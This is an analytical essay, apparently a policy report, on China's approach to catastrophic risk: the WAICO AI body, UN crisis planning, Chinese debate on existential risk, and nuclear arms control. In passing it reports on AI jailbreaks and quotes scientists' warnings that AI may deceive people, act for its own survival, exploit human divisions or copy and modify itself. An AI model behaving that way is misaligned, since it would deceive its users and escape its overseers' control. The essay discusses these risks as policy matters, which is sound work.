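The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the best available test of whether China would share power over a dangerous technology with weaker states. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xi then took the idea to a summit of national leaders, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

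| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Among the 29 that signed on 16 July 2026 | China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, South Africa |
| Signed on 30 and 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |
| Stayed out | The United States, India, every EU member state |

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries in the original group. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight that followed. By November the total was 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

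India's absence from WAICO is the most awkward for China, because India also presents itself as a voice of the Global South. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* treats India's decision not to join as a strategic choice. India instead belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group that includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. China invited the European Union to join WAICO in the autumn of 2026, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relies on a report from Brussels. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, whose official purpose is to secure supply chains for AI. Pax Silica offers smaller states no more control over the most powerful models than WAICO does.

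WAICO's founding agreement places its headquarters in Shanghai and gives it the task of promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* adds joint research, education, technology exchange and the coordination of national strategies. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, delay a model's release or penalise a member.

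In late 2026 the organisation was still taking shape. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the organisation's leadership and governance were not yet final. It had no public budget. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in early November, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

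### Complement or rival to the UN?

Xue calls the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some fields "a complete misconception". He argues that the UN, with 193 members, can bring states together and has the legitimacy to shame those that ignore its decisions. But somebody then has to carry out those decisions. He says WAICO would do that work, and he hopes more countries will join.

This has some support. WAICO's members treat the UN as the central forum, according to Klerk.ru, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative on AI. He also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which applies to China as well as the United States.

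But WAICO stands outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) points out, so the General Assembly can't instruct it or review its work. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, regards it as one of several "parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership". In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that WAICO can be effective without replacing other institutions. If it trains officials and sets standards, its members may carry Chinese practices, including state control of information, into more influential bodies.

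Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, suspects that critics like Caster overestimate WAICO's ability to set norms. She sees it mostly as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. It could still win China more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and customers for its companies. In her view, standards would spread more through the technology itself than through documents. This seems more likely, at least in the early years, because Chinese officials describe WAICO's work mainly as practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

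Neither criticism proves that China controls WAICO. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the official copy of its treaty, but some country has to do these things, and the United States has hosted the UN since its early years without controlling most of its votes. The rules on voting, funding and choosing leaders will matter far more. A good test would be whether WAICO could publish a finding that a leading Chinese model was unsafe.

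Blablová notes that in some studies leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it promoted rigorous testing. Its members would benefit directly because they are likely to use Chinese models.

WAICO's other members will also depend on decisions made in Beijing. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. There could be good safety reasons for a limit, but if China alone decided on it, the other members would be in much the same position as customers of an American company. Chatham House also observes that when Chinese leaders call for "human control" of AI, they effectively mean control by Communist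 Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. A government in Jakarta or Pretoria may also want human control of AI, but not want those bodies to exercise it.

### The Pact for the Future

The UN has tried to prepare for global catastrophes without relying on any one power. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform", which he detailed in 2023. When a shock hit many countries and several parts of life at once, as Covid-19 did, the secretary-general would bring together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and scientists under rules agreed in advance. The platform would not be a permanent body. The shocks he had in mind included pandemics, climate disasters, accidents with biological agents and major failures in cyberspace. Some governments feared that the secretary-general would gain powers that belonged to them.

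The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, did not create the platform. It asks the secretary-general to consider how the UN could respond better to "complex global shocks", within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. It also says that an armed conflict is not by itself such a shock. This exclusion leaves a large gap in a plan for catastrophes, though the permanent members of the Security Council would understandably want to keep control of how the UN responds to wars.

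Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against interference in countries' internal affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to set it aside, and 143 states agreed. China was not among the seven states that voted against the motion, even though non-interference is one of its favourite principles. The Pact then passed without a vote.

China has clearly backed the parts of the Pact that concern AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly carried out one of the Pact's decisions by setting the terms for the scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI. China's 2025 AI action plan refers to the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, and calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment takes this as a sign of real interest in a dialogue under the UN, but adds that China "increasingly believes it can control" the organisation.

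No vote on the emergency platform shows China's position, but its wider doctrine suggests that it would accept UN coordination of help when the affected governments agree, and would resist letting the secretary-general declare an emergency against a government's wishes. This matters most at the start of an outbreak, when the government with the best information may also have the strongest reason to play the outbreak down.

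### Can rules work without the strongest states?

The practical objection is that rules bind only those who accept them. The nuclear prohibition treaty has not removed any warheads, because none of its members has any. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies build the most powerful systems. It might even do harm if the public mistook it for progress and stopped pressing those two governments.

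Supporters reply that treaties led by other states have changed the behaviour of great powers before. In 1967 Latin American states agreed in the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. By 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers, including China, had ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. In 1997 a group of middle-sized states and campaigners produced a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and production and trade of the mines fell sharply.

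These examples are only partly encouraging. The nuclear powers gave up little in their promise to Latin America, since none of them had much reason to attack the region. The landmine ban has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have decided to leave it. Outsiders seem to have most influence over weapons that great powers can do without, and China and the others do not think of their nuclear arsenals that way.

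A norm can still make a threat more damaging to the state that makes it. In November 2022, after months of Russian nuclear threats, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes all five recognised nuclear powers, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Five months earlier, in Vienna, members of the prohibition treaty had condemned all nuclear threats. Campaigners see a connection and may be right, though Russia's conduct had already given governments enough reason to make the declaration.

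Smaller states also control some things that great powers need. They can refuse to host nuclear weapons or to buy AI systems that have not passed an independent test. WAICO's members could refuse untested systems together, and the practical objection is weaker in their case because China, one of the two leading AI powers, takes part in the organization. They have not yet asked China to accept any limit on the models it offers them.

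## How far Chinese debate takes up catastrophic risk

In a 2023 paper about world order, the Chinese government asked whether human civilisation could survive the crises it faces. Officials may have taken the question from a debate already under way in China, or they may simply have wanted a striking opening. Which is true matters to anyone who hopes to rely on China, because if scholars, journalists and officials regularly discuss what could destroy civilisation, some of them will notice when policy falls short, and the concern will probably outlast the paper.

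John Gittings, a former East Asia editor of the Guardian and now a research associate at the SOAS China Institute in London, has looked for Chinese debate about catastrophic risk. He has found parts of such a debate, but little sign that people in China discuss catastrophic risk as a single subject.

### Gittings's questions

In February 2024 Gittings asked whether Chinese policy on nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics includes any awareness and assessment of existential risk, and whether that awareness has changed the policy or might do so. He rightly called the effect on policy crucial, because a government can be aware of a risk without doing anything about it. He points out that the P5's 2022 affirmation that nobody can win a nuclear war was at odds with the actual nuclear postures of all five.

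Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, asked whether China sees these dangers as one long-term problem in which each can make the others worse, and how far the state would share such a gloomy outlook with the public. He credited China with paying more attention to two of the four main risks, climate change and AI. He had left AI out of his project in 2024, but now cited a growing number of Chinese research papers, public statements and government documents that treat AI safety as urgent. He was still looking for a view that covers all the risks together, because a government can relax a target for a single risk whenever it becomes inconvenient.

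A research institute could provide such a view. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that has grown considerably over two decades. Some of the field's institutes, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cover every danger that could end civilisation. Gittings had not identified a Chinese equivalent by early 2024, though Chinese researchers take part in some foreign institutes. China has large bodies that work on one danger each, including the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention and the Chinese Research Academy of Environmental Sciences. Gittings left open how far these bodies assess future risks in their own fields. Even if they do this well, a disease centre has no particular reason to study how an epidemic would affect a country that had just been through a nuclear war.

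### The words for existential risk

The usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian*, literally "survival risk". Gittings found that writers use it mostly when they translate or summarise foreign research, which they do infrequently. The main exception to this neglect is a long review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, which the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer published in April 2022. Chinese media also regularly cover the Doomsday Clock, a yearly estimate by the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of how close the world is to catastrophe.

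Gittings sets this material aside because he wants to know what people in China think, and a review of a foreign book mainly relays its author's views. That is reasonable for judging whether the government's alarm has domestic roots, but it may be too strict for judging whether a debate exists. Many debates start with foreign books, and an editor who gives *The Precipice* a lot of space presumably expects some readers to care about it.

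There is also some evidence that the term has spread further in discussions of AI. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, came across *shengcun fengxian* while searching for Chinese experts' statements on artificial general intelligence, and added it to their search terms. This suggests that Chinese writers on AI, the one field Gittings had left out, were already using the term.

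The 2023 white paper has the opposite problem, because its English text contains the word "existential" and its Chinese text has no close equivalent. In English, the survival of civilisation "has become an existential issue that must be squarely faced". The Chinese adjective is *xianshi*, which means "actual" or "realistic", so a Chinese reader reads that survival has become a real and present issue. A foreign reader who knows the literature on existential risk may wrongly conclude that the State Council has adopted its vocabulary.

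| Chinese term | Plain meaning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险) | survival risk, the usual term for existential risk | Mostly accounts of foreign research, and some writing on AI |
| *xianshi* (现实) | actual, realistic | The 2023 white paper, whose official English version has "existential" |
| *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) | artificial general intelligence | Writing on advanced AI |
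| *duiqi* (对齐) | alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend | Writing on advanced AI |

The Chinese text is alarming even without the mistranslation, which added only the link to a foreign field of study. As Gittings says, it still raises the question of whether civilisation can survive, and he finds it hard to think of a comparable policy statement from any other major power. Measuring Chinese concern by counting a keyword such as *shengcun fengxian* could therefore easily miss the bleakest sentence the Chinese government has published on the subject.

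### What commentators made of the white paper

A Chinese white paper usually produces a wave of articles by officials, party journals and academics explaining its importance. Gittings read some of the articles that followed the 2023 paper and found that they rarely discussed its opening lines about immense and unprecedented crises, or its later image of nuclear war as a sword of Damocles. They mostly covered themes from Xi's earlier statements, such as opposition to hegemony, a multipolar world, the benefits of China's cultural heritage, and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, the only specific threat to the world was the harm done by "hegemonic, high-handed, and bullying acts".

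He does not say how many articles he read, so "rarely" is his impression. If it is right, it is probably his most telling finding, because quoting a State Council white paper is about as safe as political writing gets in China. Any commentator who wanted to discuss the survival of civilisation could have quoted the white paper on it, but most quoted other parts.

The white paper made that choice easy, because its proposals on nuclear weapons were old. Gittings writes that a serious set of new ideas might have included limits on arms, cuts to arsenals, international inspection or new nuclear-free zones. An academic who wanted to build on the passage would have had to suggest measures that the government had just declined to propose.

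### Six journals in 2024

Gittings also surveyed the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign-affairs journals. He took the list from Shaun Breslin and Ren Xiao, who had studied how Chinese academics write about international relations. Few articles dealt with the global crisis described in the white paper, and those did so only to a limited extent.

Gittings describes in detail a special issue of *World Economics and Politics*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called "A turbulent world and national security". The issue mainly discussed the academic discipline of national security that China, as a great power, needs to defend its integrity and borders. A final essay briefly covered threats that require a global response, including climate change, terrorism, transnational crime, pandemics and refugees. That list includes two of the four main catastrophic risks, climate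 change and pandemics, along with problems that are serious but couldn't plausibly end civilisation. The other two, nuclear war and AI, don't appear in Gittings's summary.

This evidence is useful but limited, because it comes from one person reading one year of one kind of journal. Gittings doesn't say how many articles the six journals published or what he counted as addressing the crisis, so nobody could repeat the exercise exactly. The white paper also came out only in September 2023, so authors may have finished some of the 2024 articles before they saw it.

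The choice of journals matters even more, because specialists in foreign affairs write about states. A Chinese virologist worried about a pandemic far worse than Covid-19 would publish in a medical journal, and a computer scientist worried about runaway AI would probably write for other computer scientists. Gittings also makes no comparison with other countries. The same survey of six leading British or American journals of international relations might well find only a handful of articles on the collapse of civilisation too, in which case the gap would have more to do with the academic study of international relations than with China.

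The survey shows only that China's leading foreign-affairs scholars did not make catastrophic risk a major subject in 2024. The broader claim that China lacks a debate about it is inferred from this lack of attention. The missing institute and the commentary on the white paper give that inference some support, but it does not extend to 2025 or 2026.

Gittings thinks that more systematic work on existential risk may emerge from other parts of Chinese scholarship. "Big history", which places the human past within the history of the universe, has become more popular, and so have global history and "global symbiosis", a theory that starts from countries' dependence on one another. All three move away from a China-centred view of world politics. Gittings names Xia Liping of Tongji University in Shanghai as a prominent figure and quotes his argument that no country can solve these problems alone.

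That sentence could come from any of the white papers. Xia has also praised China's nuclear doctrine for its humanitarianism and said that it had "commanded higher morality within the international community" than the strategies of other powers. He may be right, given China's pledge of no first use and its smaller arsenal. But a field that studies catastrophic risk needs people who will ask how their own country adds to it, and China's expanding arsenal is an obvious place to begin.

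### Xin Ping's warning

The clearest apparent counter-example to Gittings is a commentary published under the name Xin Ping in the Macau Post Daily, an English-language newspaper, in August 2025. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as threats to human existence. Xin (2025), in *Coexistence or nonexistence*, connects these risks by imagining what a superintelligent AI would see if it studied humanity: wars that could turn nuclear, a worsening climate, the threat of new pandemics, and people too divided to deal with any of it. He then asks whether such a system would be tempted to exploit those divisions to control or replace us.

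This is very close to the unified view that Gittings was looking for, though the ideas are largely imported. Xin cites Ord's one-in-six estimate as a research finding of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, but it is Ord's personal judgement. Of the four dangers, Xin singles out AI as particularly alarming because it could escape human control.

The second half of the commentary is about the United States. Xin says that it keeps more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, has cut funding for public health research, plans to leave the Paris Agreement again and is trying to "decouple" from China in technology. He says China calls for solidarity and champions true multilateralism. He does not mention China's own warheads or coal plants, or any Chinese commitment that a reader could check. He blames pandemics on habitat loss, factory farming and crowded cities, and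 does not mention delays in reporting an outbreak.

It is also unclear who Xin Ping is. A note under the article describes him as a commentator on international affairs who writes regularly for Xinhua, Global Times, China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN, all state or party media. The name also appears on a Global Times opinion piece from November 2024 and on an article about a Chinese video game in the Australian outlet Pearls and Irritations.

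Xin Ping may be one person or a pen name for a group. China Media Project's *Beijing Frames the Seoul Visit* (2025) explains that People's Daily uses invented bylines for teams that write on behalf of the leadership. Some of these bylines end in "ping", which sounds like the first part of *pinglun*, the Chinese word for commentary. Xin Ping fits that pattern, but so do many real people's names, and it isn't among the bylines that China Media Project lists.

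In 2023 the US State Department accused the Chinese government of going further and inventing a commentator, Yi Fan, whose articles appeared in Asia, Africa and Latin America (Fortune, 2023). China's foreign ministry replied that the office behind the accusation was itself a source of disinformation. The dispute does not concern Xin Ping, so it would be unfair to call him a fake.

Whoever he is, the commentary shows that a regular contributor to Chinese state media thinks existential risk is a good subject for foreign readers and finds it easy to combine with criticism of Washington. It isn't evidence that anyone in China was discussing the subject in Chinese.

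### Scientists who warn of extinction

The evidence from Chinese AI scientists is much stronger. Several of the country's most senior researchers have said publicly that AI could end humanity or escape its control, and they have been saying it for years:

- **Fang Binxing**, a security specialist known for his part in building China's system of internet censorship, warned in 2020 of AI systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Such systems would be a disaster for humanity, he wrote.
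- **Zhang Ya-Qin**, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and said it might have been best if people had never discovered uranium and radium.
- **Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that there was a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that nobody had yet given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect people.
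- **Andrew Yao**, a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, said in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough. He called for attention to "existential risks".

Wasil and Durgin report the statements by Fang and Zhang, and MIRI reports those by Zeng and Yao. Zeng has gone furthest. He signed the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause giant AI experiments, as well as the US-based Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In April 2026 he told Senator Sanders's panel that there was no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

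These scientists have also issued warnings with foreigners. Yao and Zhang signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. One of these statements, from 2024, said that unsafe AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan also helped write a 2024 article in *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites as part of the literature on extreme AI risk.

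Wasil and Durgin made the main attempt to collect such views in 2024, when China had no official AI safety institute and most Chinese language models were well behind the American ones. They began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, found related terms, and gathered public statements from officials, senior academics and technical experts likely to advise the government. Durgin translated those that had no English version. They then did something similar for the United States. They concluded that experts in both countries worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control, and that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had raised existential risk.

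The researchers deliberately looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collections show that some important people hold these views, but not how many. They did not try to describe the debate about whether such risks are plausible, and a Chinese professor who dismissed the idea would not have appeared. They acknowledge this and call their approach subjective. The American collection concentrates on politicians and on testimony to government bodies, while the Chinese one draws more on scientists. If American politicians seem more worried about extinction than Chinese officials in these collections, that mostly reflects how the researchers searched.

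Wasil and Durgin searched in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, so at least some of the warnings were available to readers there. This counts against the suspicion that Chinese scientists give such warnings only to please foreigners.

The minority has since become more influential. Yao, Zeng and Xue are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's AI safety institute, and Xi himself has spoken of preventing a loss of control. Gittings would have missed most of this in his journals, because computer scientists don't usually publish in *World Economics and Politics*. But the scientists' warnings aren't quite what he was looking for either, because they are about AI, and the quoted statements mention nuclear weapons mainly as a comparison. China seems to have a real debate about catastrophic risk from AI, but not about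 catastrophic risks in general.

### What scholars and campaigners can say

The gaps in the debate may reflect what people think, or only what they can safely publish. The best evidence of political limits concerns environmental campaigners. Gittings writes that Chinese groups such as Friends of Nature and the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs take care not to cross political red lines. Challenging a local policy is safer for them than challenging a national one, and the atmosphere has become less permissive since the 2000s.

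This rule makes catastrophic risk especially awkward to campaign on. A group that wants cleaner rivers can complain about a factory and the county officials who protect it, but national leaders decide how many warheads China should have, how much coal it should burn in 2035 and when to tell the world about a new virus. Almost any criticism of those decisions is the kind that campaigners have learned to avoid.

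The record differs from one risk to another:

- **Climate change.** Chinese scholars have asked whether the slogan of an "ecological civilisation" affects actual decisions, and whether local officials carry out what Beijing wants. Some of these scholars work on the mainland, but most work outside it.
- **Pandemics.** Early in the Covid-19 outbreak, *Qiushi* published what Gittings calls a fairly candid list of shortcomings, including weak disease-control institutions at all levels, a poor mechanism for emergencies and too little public education. This was criticism of the system's capacity from inside the party, which is easier to publish than an outsider's criticism of what leaders decided.
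- **Nuclear weapons.** Gittings cites Chinese scholars who give their country's policy moral credit. The questions he reports about the growth of the arsenal and the durability of no first use have no named Chinese author.
- **AI.** Scientists warn of extinction in public and keep their senior posts. Their warnings are about a technology, however, and mostly don't accuse the government of anything.

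The evidence doesn't show that censorship explains all of this. The US Global Engagement Center's *How the People's Republic of China Seeks to Reshape the Global Information* (2023) accuses Beijing of using intimidation to encourage self-censorship on sensitive subjects. Its examples of subjects on which China suppresses criticism are Taiwan, human rights, the South China Sea and the economy. The report comes from a rival government and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Fear also can't easily explain why commentators ignored the darkest lines of an official white paper.

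Academic incentives may explain that better. Since 2014 Xi has promoted a "holistic" idea of national security that extends from political stability to nuclear, ecological and biological dangers, and universities now treat national security studies as its own discipline. Young scholars can therefore write about pandemics or AI within an established field, as long as they ask how these things threaten China. The special issue that Gittings describes follows this pattern, with several essays on national security and a short final one on the security of humanity as a whole. The approach can produce good work on disease control or laboratory safety. It is less suited to nuclear weapons, because a new missile field that seems to protect China may add to the danger for humanity.

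Research funding could have the same effect, since the state pays for most social science in China and has long published lists of topics it wants scholars to propose. But Gittings doesn't discuss grants, so any claim that Chinese academics neglect extinction because nobody will fund the work is a guess.

Some of the discussion may also take place in private. Chinese experts often write confidential reports for officials, and a scholar with doubts about nuclear policy would be much more likely to express them there than in a journal. Wasil and Durgin say that their study gives no insight into private discussions among policymakers. Reports that raise such doubts, if they exist, might influence policy more than a public debate would, but they can't do much to reassure other countries, which can't read them.

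### From awareness to policy

Gittings thought the effect on policy mattered most, and on AI, where awareness is greatest, that effect has so far been modest. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), catastrophic risk from advanced AI entered Chinese policy recently and through non-binding documents, while the binding rules focus on what AI systems may output. The paper also cites a Concordia AI survey, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

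A 2024 technical document on generative AI security, which Wasil and Durgin quote, addresses both content control and long-term risk. In it, China's main cybersecurity standards committee told companies to suspend any user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. The committee also told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks from models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to treat such models with caution.

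## Nuclear arms control and the question of who moves first

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and announced the same day that it would never be the first to use one. It has repeated that promise for more than sixty years. It has also never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal, and says that the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, must first cut theirs deeply.

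American officials think this argument is out of date because China's arsenal has grown quickly, and they want Beijing to negotiate now. Chinese officials agree that nuclear weapons should be eliminated, so the two governments mainly disagree about when China's duty to negotiate begins.

The answer matters to other countries too, because even a smaller arsenal can be a global danger. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that soot from a war between India and Pakistan, which each have far fewer warheads than China, could ruin harvests and starve more than two billion people. Other scientists doubt that so much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but if the estimate is even roughly right, China already has enough warheads to endanger countries it has no quarrel with.

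### China's case

If every nuclear-armed state kept a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, only an accident or a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all keep the option of using them first. China offered these four states a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994, proposed one again in 2024, and returned to the idea in its latest white paper on arms control, published in November 2025. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, Chinese officials acknowledge in the white paper that they want to reduce nuclear risks, and they propose doing so by having all five permanent members of the UN Security Council adopt China's no-first-use policy.

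China's other argument is that its arsenal is much smaller. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal has a "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament and should make drastic reductions (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026). He seems to have meant the United States, although Russia has more warheads.

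In 1978 the UN General Assembly agreed that all nuclear-armed states have a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament, particularly those with the largest arsenals. This supports China's claim that Washington and Moscow bear more responsibility, but the Assembly did not say that the others may wait until those two have finished. The duty to negotiate under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also makes no exception for small arsenals.

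In 1982 China said that it would join in disarmament if the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. The two countries then had more than 50,000 warheads between them. The United States and Russia now have about 10,500, roughly four-fifths fewer. Later in the 1980s, Chinese diplomats dropped the figure of one half and began to ask for "drastic" cuts. Critics can fairly accuse China of changing its terms, though a Chinese official could reply that the United States and Russia each still have at least eight times as many warheads as China and that neither has stopped improving its weapons.

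Xia Liping's claim that Chinese doctrine has a higher moral standing than that of other powers rests on this record of restraint. Gittings points out that other nuclear powers also profess good intentions, and asks whether China's humanitarianism influences its policy. The best evidence that it does has always been the way China stores its weapons. For decades it kept warheads apart from missiles, which makes a surprise attack slow to prepare and fairly easy to notice. A pledge alone is weaker evidence, because a state can make one without changing its war plans. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact documents later showed that its planners still expected to use them early in a war, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

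The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics call a no-first-use treaty unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. The second criticism probably concerns American allies. Japan and South Korea rely partly on the threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons first to defend them, and if Washington gave up that threat, they might want weapons of their own. Beijing plainly fears a nuclear-armed Japan. In the same speech, Li accused an unnamed state, clearly Japan, of accumulating plutonium and openly advocating nuclear weapons. China's proposal could therefore encourage Japan to seek the weapons that Beijing wants to keep it from having.

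### The build-up

The best-known public estimates of China's arsenal come largely from the same few people. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, which they published with two co-authors in July (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), gives a rounder figure of about 600, with more in production. The Pentagon, which makes its own estimate, said in its December 2025 report that the stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024 and would pass 1,000 by 2030, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

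By the Pentagon's count, China added about 100 warheads a year between 2020 and 2024. SIPRI's figures suggest that it added only about 20 in 2025, and the Pentagon had already noticed slower production in 2024 but did not explain it. To reach 1,000 warheads by January 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year from 2026. At 20 a year, it would reach that total in 2045. One slow year is weak evidence of the future pace, though, because that depends on how quickly China fills its new missile silos and makes plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

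Changes in China's missiles and their readiness may matter more than the number of warheads. China has built about 320 silos. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Most Chinese warheads are still in storage, but up to 34 may now be with operational forces, including some on a submarine that is almost always on patrol.

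China is also developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think that, together with the deployed warheads, it would strengthen China's ability to retaliate. Early warning lets a country launch its missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. But if China launched in response to a false warning, it would be striking first by mistake, despite its pledge of no first use.

#### Secrecy

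China doesn't publish the size of its arsenal. The United States last declassified its figure in 2024, when it reported 3,748 warheads in its military stockpile as of September 2023. According to *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis from the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, China reasons that a country that promises not to strike first needs weapons that can survive a first strike, and that if its arsenal is small, revealing information about those weapons could help an enemy destroy them. The analysis concludes that even an attractive offer won't easily overcome China's objection to inspections, because the objection follows from Chinese doctrine.

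This is a good argument for hiding the location of mobile missiles and submarines. It is a much weaker reason to hide the total, since knowing that China has 620 warheads doesn't tell anyone where they are. It also applies less well to silos, which satellites can see, though an enemy may not know which silos hold missiles.

Other countries are becoming more secretive too. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile, and official figures on deployed American and Russian weapons ended with the treaty that required them. Washington can still reasonably ask China for more openness, but its own example is now less persuasive.

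#### The testing allegation

The United States also accuses China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. Both say they observe a moratorium on testing. In February 2026 an American official said China had carried out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020 and tried to hide it from seismic monitors. The international organisation that monitors tests said its system detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. However, a very small explosion could escape detection.

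When President Trump made a broader accusation in November 2025, China's foreign ministry replied that China was keeping to its moratorium. In October 2026 Li told the UN committee that all such commitments "must be honored". Chinese and American officials have since discussed the allegation quietly on the sidelines of international meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Visits to each other's test sites could help settle such disputes but would require openness that Beijing resists.

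### Why China is building more

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues that China has kept its old nuclear strategy but now applies it to a different adversary. Many people in Washington think instead that China has given up its policy of keeping only a small deterrent and is trying to quickly match the United States. Hui Zhang, who has written a technical history of China's nuclear weapons, uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size of the force has depended on whom China's leaders saw as their main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and eventually judged it sufficient.

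A country could keep a policy of retaliation and still want many more warheads. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an attacker can destroy 90% of China's warheads and missile defences can stop half of the rest. With 200 warheads, China would have 20 left after the attack, and 10 would reach their targets. With 620, about 31 would get through. If better detection then let the attacker destroy 97%, China would have only about 19 of its 620 warheads left, and about 9 would get through, roughly the same number as with 200 warheads before detection improved.

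The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found that some military researchers fear American AI could find Chinese missiles more quickly and make a first strike look feasible, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. According to the report, Xi began expanding China's nuclear arsenal about a decade ago so that enough weapons would survive an attack. The planned American missile shield, "Golden Dome", is presumably another reason for the expansion. It could cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht weltweit zu*.

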